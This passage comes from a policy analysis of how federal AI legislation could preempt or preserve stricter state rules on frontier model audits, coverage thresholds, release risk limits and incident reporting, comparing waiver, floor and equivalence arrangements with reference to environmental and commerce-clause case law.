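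The next table shows how a dispute over a stricter state rule would proceed under each arrangement. An equivalence clause is part of state law and matters only if federal law allows the state rule, so for that arrangement the table assumes a federal floor.

| Arrangement | Who decides | By when | What binds meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floor | A court, if someone sues | No deadline | Federal and state rules |
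| California-style waiver | A federal agency, when the state applies | No deadline in the car statute | Federal rule only |
| Superfund-style waiver | A federal agency, for one developer or model | No deadline in the Superfund statute | Federal and state rules |
| Truck-style review | A federal agency, for the whole rule | No deadline, and a review can start at any time | Federal and state rules |
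| State equivalence clause | A state agency | No deadline | Federal and state rules |

The likely results differ by rule:

| Arrangement | Audit rule | Coverage rule | Release limit | Mixed package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain floor | Stands | Probably stands | Uncertain | 48-hour reports stand; audits stay yearly |
| California-style waiver | Depends on the test of local need | Depends on the test of local need | Refused if developers cannot meet it in time | Could win approval as a whole |
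| Superfund-style waiver | Waived for some of the largest developers | Stands, even if costly | Waived if nobody can measure the risk | 48-hour reports stand; audits stay yearly |
| Truck-style review | At risk | At risk | At great risk | 48-hour reports at risk; audits stay yearly |
| State equivalence clause | State rule stays | State can accept the federal duties | State limit stays | State can accept the federal audit but not the 72 hours |

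### More frequent audits

A developer that hires an auditor every six months also meets the federal requirement of one audit a year, so a federal floor would easily work for the audit rule.

The state's extra audit is harder to defend if a federal agency can review it. Under the bill, a licensed verification organization must already report at least every six months on developers that have spent at least $10 billion. Under a Superfund-style waiver, such a company could argue that these reports achieve the same result as the state's audit, since Superfund allows waivers when another method performs equally well. A company that had spent $2 billion would have no such reports and would need to hire the auditor. Under truck-style review, the agency could find that a second audit had no safety benefit, much as federal regulators did with California's break rules for truck drivers, and the audit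 rule would then be void for every developer.

Under a California-style waiver, the state rule would easily count as protective enough because it is stricter than the federal one. But it could fail the car statute's test of compelling and extraordinary conditions, because a dangerous model threatens Ohio as much as California. An official who applied the EPA's 2008 view of greenhouse gases could refuse nearly any state rule on catastrophic risk.

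### Smaller developers

A state rule that applied the same duties to more companies would be more protective in the ordinary sense, but developers could challenge it using the bill's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives. The Under Secretary must set any new thresholds to cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and "not encompass those whose activities do not". A company below the threshold could claim that federal officials had decided it was safe enough to leave alone, and that the state rule frustrates that decision. A similar argument defeated the airbag claims in *Geier*.

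The argument is weaker if Congress expressly saves more protective state laws, since nearly every federal threshold leaves someone out. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a state law may cover more developers. The issue will probably become more important, because the Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and can raise but not lower them.

A small developer would have little chance of getting a Superfund-style waiver, because cost alone is not a ground for one when a company is paying. It would have a better chance under truck-style review, where it could argue that the state rule unreasonably burdens interstate commerce.

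An equivalence clause works well here. The state could accept the federal duties as they stand, and a small developer could declare that it would follow them. If the developer then failed to hire an auditor, the state could penalize it even though the federal act did not apply.

### A limit on risk

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, but its expected benefits are much larger than the expected loss. It would pass the bill's test for the largest developers, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, but its annual risk would be ten times the state's limit.

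Under a floor, the state would argue that a ban on releasing the model is more protective than a federal act that allows it. The developer would reply that Congress chose to weigh benefits, and that a flat limit defeats this choice. According to the summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill makes emergency orders the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That wording helps the state slightly because it doesn't mention state officials, but a court could still rule for either side.

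Before granting a California-style waiver for AI, the agency would have to ask whether any developer could bring a model's risk below 1 in 1,000 and prove it. At present nobody can estimate such a risk reliably. A developer can always obey the limit by withholding the model, but that would not be enough for a waiver. Carmakers could likewise have stopped selling light trucks to obey the nitrogen oxide limit that the EPA rejected in 1973, but the EPA asked whether they could build trucks that met it.

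The same difficulty would support a Superfund-style waiver for technical impracticability, but only for that model. A developer might also seek a waiver on the ground that meeting the standard creates more risk than the alternative, for example if the model helps companies find and repair flaws in their software. Truck-style review would be the most dangerous for the state, because a rule that keeps a product out of the state plainly burdens commerce.

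### A mixed package

Only a California-style waiver could let the state keep both parts of the package. The state would find that faster incident reports do more for safety than yearly audits, and the agency could reject that finding only if it was arbitrary. Congress would also have to treat compliance with the state's package as compliance with the federal act. Otherwise, developers would still need a yearly audit despite the state's concession.

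Congress allowed such trades for cars because one tight limit could make another harder to meet. Reporting an incident within 48 hours does not make an audit harder, so a state could adopt the 48-hour deadline and keep the yearly audit. The other arrangements reach that result by treating each part separately.

### What applies until someone decides

In most of these disputes, the default matters as much as the test. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without needing Senate approval, so decisions on state rules would probably follow the administration's views closely. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the current Secretary, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. If state rules needed a waiver of preemption, an unsympathetic office could block them by not answering, whereas under a federal floor, stricter state rules would stay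 in effect even if the office did nothing.

The starting position also affects the legal risk. Justice Thomas has questioned whether agency action can ever displace state law. A California-style waiver avoids that objection because the statute voids the state rule and the agency only lifts the ban. Superfund-style waivers and truck-style review are open to it because the agency's own decision displaces the rule.

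Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) proposes combining a federal baseline that states can exceed with waivers that let them depart from the federal scheme provisionally, subject to review. The model is Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes. A Medicaid waiver frees a state from some federal conditions so that it can try something new, whereas California's waiver lets it enforce a stricter car standard. If a federal baseline already lets states go further, they need a waiver only to do something different or looser, such as the mixed package. Hung's examples are safeguards against discrimination in hiring and bias in predictive policing. A state can test those on the employers and police forces within its borders, but it would find it much harder to run a local experiment on a frontier model.

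The best argument against any waiver system comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) warned of a "de facto preclearance system" in which state lawmakers hesitate because federal officials, or the next administration, might reinterpret what the law allows. Alvarez was criticizing a possible ban on state AI laws, with enforcement left solely to the federal government. The warning applies even more to a California-style waiver, since a state would actually need permission and a later administration could try to revoke it.

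According to Alvarez, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would allow the suspension of federal rules that AI companies identify as obstacles to developing or deploying their systems. It would not help a state that wanted a stricter rule.

### Grounds for refusal

Congress could adapt the car waiver for AI by dropping the test of local need, which is the test that states would find hardest to meet. An agency might then have to approve a stricter state rule unless opponents proved that developers could not comply in time, or that complying would force them to break federal law. The burden of proof would stay on opponents, as in *MEMA*.

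A test of the burden on interstate commerce would be riskier for states, especially if the agency could add up the burdens of other states' similar laws. An audit rule might pass when one state had adopted it but fail once ten had. Congress could prevent this by telling the agency to judge what a developer would spend to comply with all the rules together. If one audit satisfied ten identical state laws, the agency would count its cost only once.

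Superfund's waiver for state standards that are applied inconsistently would also be useful. A state might enforce its rule only against developers based elsewhere, and a federal agency could then set the rule aside. This would restrain unfair states without limiting how strict the others could be.

### Deadlines and the pace of model releases

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and by June 12 the public was using Fable 5, a model of the same class. The chemicals law's 110-day deadline is longer than that interval. The EPA spent five years on California's refueling rule, and developers would release many generations of models in that time.

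Delaying some rules does more harm than delaying others. If an agency takes four months to approve the audit rule, the state loses at most one audit. But if the release limit takes that long, a developer could release a dangerous model in the meantime, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

Congress could therefore set a short deadline for the agency to decide on state rules about releases, and treat the rules as approved if the agency missed it. The bill already gives the Secretary only 30 days to hear and decide a company's challenge to a provisional emergency order. A decision on a state rule would involve more parties and be less urgent, but it need not take years.

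An expiry date would avoid the need for an agency decision. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, the writer Dean Ball proposes a federal transparency requirement for frontier developers. In exchange, it would displace state laws on four subjects, including algorithmic pricing and discrimination, for three years, according to Bullock. Bullock thought three years might be too long, because ChatGPT had been out for less than three years when he wrote, and suggested two. States would recover their powers on the expiry date unless Congress acted again, so delay in Congress would favor them, but until then they would have no remedy, however dangerous new models became.

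### Copying by other states

Under the Clean Air Act, other states can copy California's car standards but cannot change them. A similar rule for AI would limit developers to two sets of requirements, federal ones and those of the leading state.

Congress would have to choose which states could set stricter standards. In 1967 it used a cutoff date that only California met. If an AI statute allowed only states that had enacted frontier laws by the end of 2026, California, New York and Illinois would qualify. Utah would be excluded, even though Representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session. Letting Utah copy an approved law would only partly make up for excluding it.

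The number of states that copy a rule can also determine whether it improves a product or just keeps it out of those states. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion a year, and bringing it under the release limit would cost $2 billion. If only one state, with 10% of the market, has the limit, the developer withholds the model there and loses $1 billion. If three such states have the limit, withholding it would cost $3 billion, so the developer pays the $2 billion and people in every state get the safer model.

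Copying matters less for duties that a company performs once. People in every state can read a published safety framework, whichever state required it. By copying the requirement, other states would gain mainly the power to sue if the company broke its promises.

### Courts

Under a floor, courts decide whether a state rule is more protective, and judges in different parts of the country may disagree about what that means. A definition would help, as it does for medical privacy. Congress could say that a state rule is more protective if it shortens a reporting deadline, requires more frequent audits, covers more developers or lowers the permitted risk. That would preserve the audit and coverage rules without much litigation and make the release limit much easier to defend.

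If an agency decides waiver petitions, Congress should also consider what happens when a court sets aside a refusal. California won its case over washing machines, but the court only sent the petition back to the agency, so the state still had no waiver. An AI statute could let the state rule take effect as soon as a court set aside the refusal, while the agency reconsidered. Congress could also have states challenge refusals in the same federal court in Washington, D.C., that would hear developers' challenges to emergency orders.

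### Protection from later governments

The car waivers have been insecure partly because section 209 does not mention withdrawal. An AI statute could allow the agency to withdraw a waiver only after proving that the facts had changed and giving the state a year's notice. A new administration could still try to withdraw one, but a change of policy alone would not be a valid reason.

Congress could also provide that a waiver decision is an order, not a rule, under the Congressional Review Act. That would resolve, for AI, the question Judge Howell faced over cars. A later Congress could still repeal the waiver by ordinary statute, but it would normally need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster. This protection is limited because the Senate interprets its own procedures, and in 2025 it used the Act's fast-track procedure despite the parliamentarian's advice.

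Under a floor, a hostile administration would have to persuade Congress to change the statute or a court to hold the state law void, because there is no waiver to withdraw. Truck-style review gives states much less security, since each new administration can review the same rule again.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Carmakers could comply with two standards because they could build two kinds of car. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that AI models are different because a model costs a great deal to develop but relatively little to supply to one more customer, and a developer can base many products on it. A developer that faced two limits on a model's properties would usually build one model that met the stricter limit. The two-standard compromise would then produce a single national standard set by the strictest state.

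This is a good reason for Congress to decide how safe a model must be. It is a weaker reason to displace state duties to disclose, audit and report, since a developer can send different documents about the same model to different states. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the few state bills on model developers dealt largely with transparency, and that the feared conflict among state laws had not occurred.

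They also describe how Congress dealt with a state that went too far. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food, although a broad expert consensus held that such food posed no extra risk. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a statute that replaced it with a much weaker federal rule. A federal floor for AI would also let states adopt mistaken rules, but Congress could correct them. Congress had a reason to act quickly on food labels because about half the states were considering similar laws, so an AI developer facing a single strict state might wait longer.

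Car emissions are also much easier to measure than the effects of AI safety rules. A laboratory can measure two cars' emissions in grams per mile, but no comparable test shows which of two safety frameworks prevents more catastrophes. An agency would therefore have no common unit for comparing AI rules "in the aggregate".

California also had an expert staff for its car rules. Bullock doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a complex audit program for technology companies based elsewhere, and argues that the federal government should start building its own expertise now because doing so takes years. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, has questioned whether federal agencies have that expertise.

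AI is the easier case in one respect. The bill imposes duties on each developer separately and sets no national average, so becoming safer to satisfy one state would not allow a company to be less safe in another.

### What *National Pork Producers v. Ross* lets a state reach

California bans the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the ban mostly affects farms that California does not govern. Pork producers argued that the Constitution implicitly forbids such a ban by giving Congress power over interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court let the ban stand.

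No justice accepted the producers' broadest argument, that a state law is void if its practical effect is to control business in other states. The ban applied equally to farmers in California and elsewhere, and producers who disliked it could sell their pork in other states.

The producers also claimed that the ban's burden on commerce clearly exceeded its benefits. They lost this claim 5 to 4, but no majority agreed on the reason. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh the cost of pork against the treatment of pigs. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim go forward.

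Under the decision, Illinois can probably require an audit of any company that offers a model to people in Illinois, even if the company does all its work in California. The release limit is also defensible as long as it covers only what developers offer to residents. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be more vulnerable. A developer cannot publish weights online and reliably keep them out of one state, so the ban would in practice control publication everywhere. The Court distinguished California's pork rule from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

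Models that a company uses only internally are harder for most states to regulate. Illinois residents don't buy these models, for example, so Illinois has to tie its rule to the company's other products. California can regulate a laboratory in San Francisco because the work happens there, which may give the state a special role in AI even if Congress doesn't grant it one.

*Ross* matters only where Congress has not displaced the state law. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, the Court struck down another California ban on selling pork because of a federal preemption clause. If Congress chooses a floor, it should say that states may set stricter rules even if these burden interstate commerce. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Court held that an ordinary savings clause preserved only the state's existing powers and did not authorize the state to burden commerce.

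### One national standard or the strongest state's

Alvarez wants a federal floor modeled on the Clean Air Act. But the report's main example of state leadership is California's car program, which needed federal permission. The limits on power plants and refineries would have been a better example, since states can tighten those without it. The best objection to Alvarez's floor is that a power plant stays in one state while an AI model is sold in all of them, so a strict state's mistakes would affect the other states too.

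The technology industry wants one national standard. At a panel on December 1, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the goal was a harmonized national approach, not preemption for its own sake. His example, reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but none of the four invented rules creates a similar conflict. Schruers also worried about the cost to smaller businesses, a concern that applies to the coverage rule but hardly to companies that have spent $1 billion on AI.

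Broadband Breakfast reported CCIA's estimate that preemption would bring the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but that figure does not settle much either. If ten developers each paid $10 million a year for an extra audit, they would spend $900 million over nine years, or 0.15% of CCIA's estimate. A release limit could cost far more if it kept a popular model off the market. The case for uniformity is therefore much stronger for rules that limit which models people can use than for rules about paperwork.

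Schruers made the more useful point that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If every state used the same method, a developer could reuse most of the work even where states required audits at different intervals.

Butler proposed that Congress find the strongest protections in state law and match them. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under ordinary preemption doctrine, without a broad preemption clause. The July bill comes close to matching the strongest state rules on reporting deadlines and audits, but not on whistleblowers. The strongest state law in 2027 may not be the strongest in 2029, so Butler's plan would work only if states could keep passing stronger laws after Congress acted, which would make it a floor in practice.

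Fiefia would divide the work by subject, with states handling children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government handling catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is close to what section 9 would do, and it would leave all four invented rules to the federal government. But he objected to the June draft's three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill's permanent bar.

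His own Utah bill dealt largely with matters he would assign to the federal government. He can reasonably answer that states have to act until Congress does. It is harder to say what should happen if Congress acts once and then lets its rules go out of date, because states would have given up the power to respond. None of the three panelists expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. For now, the equivalence clause is the only one of the five arrangements in any enacted frontier AI law.
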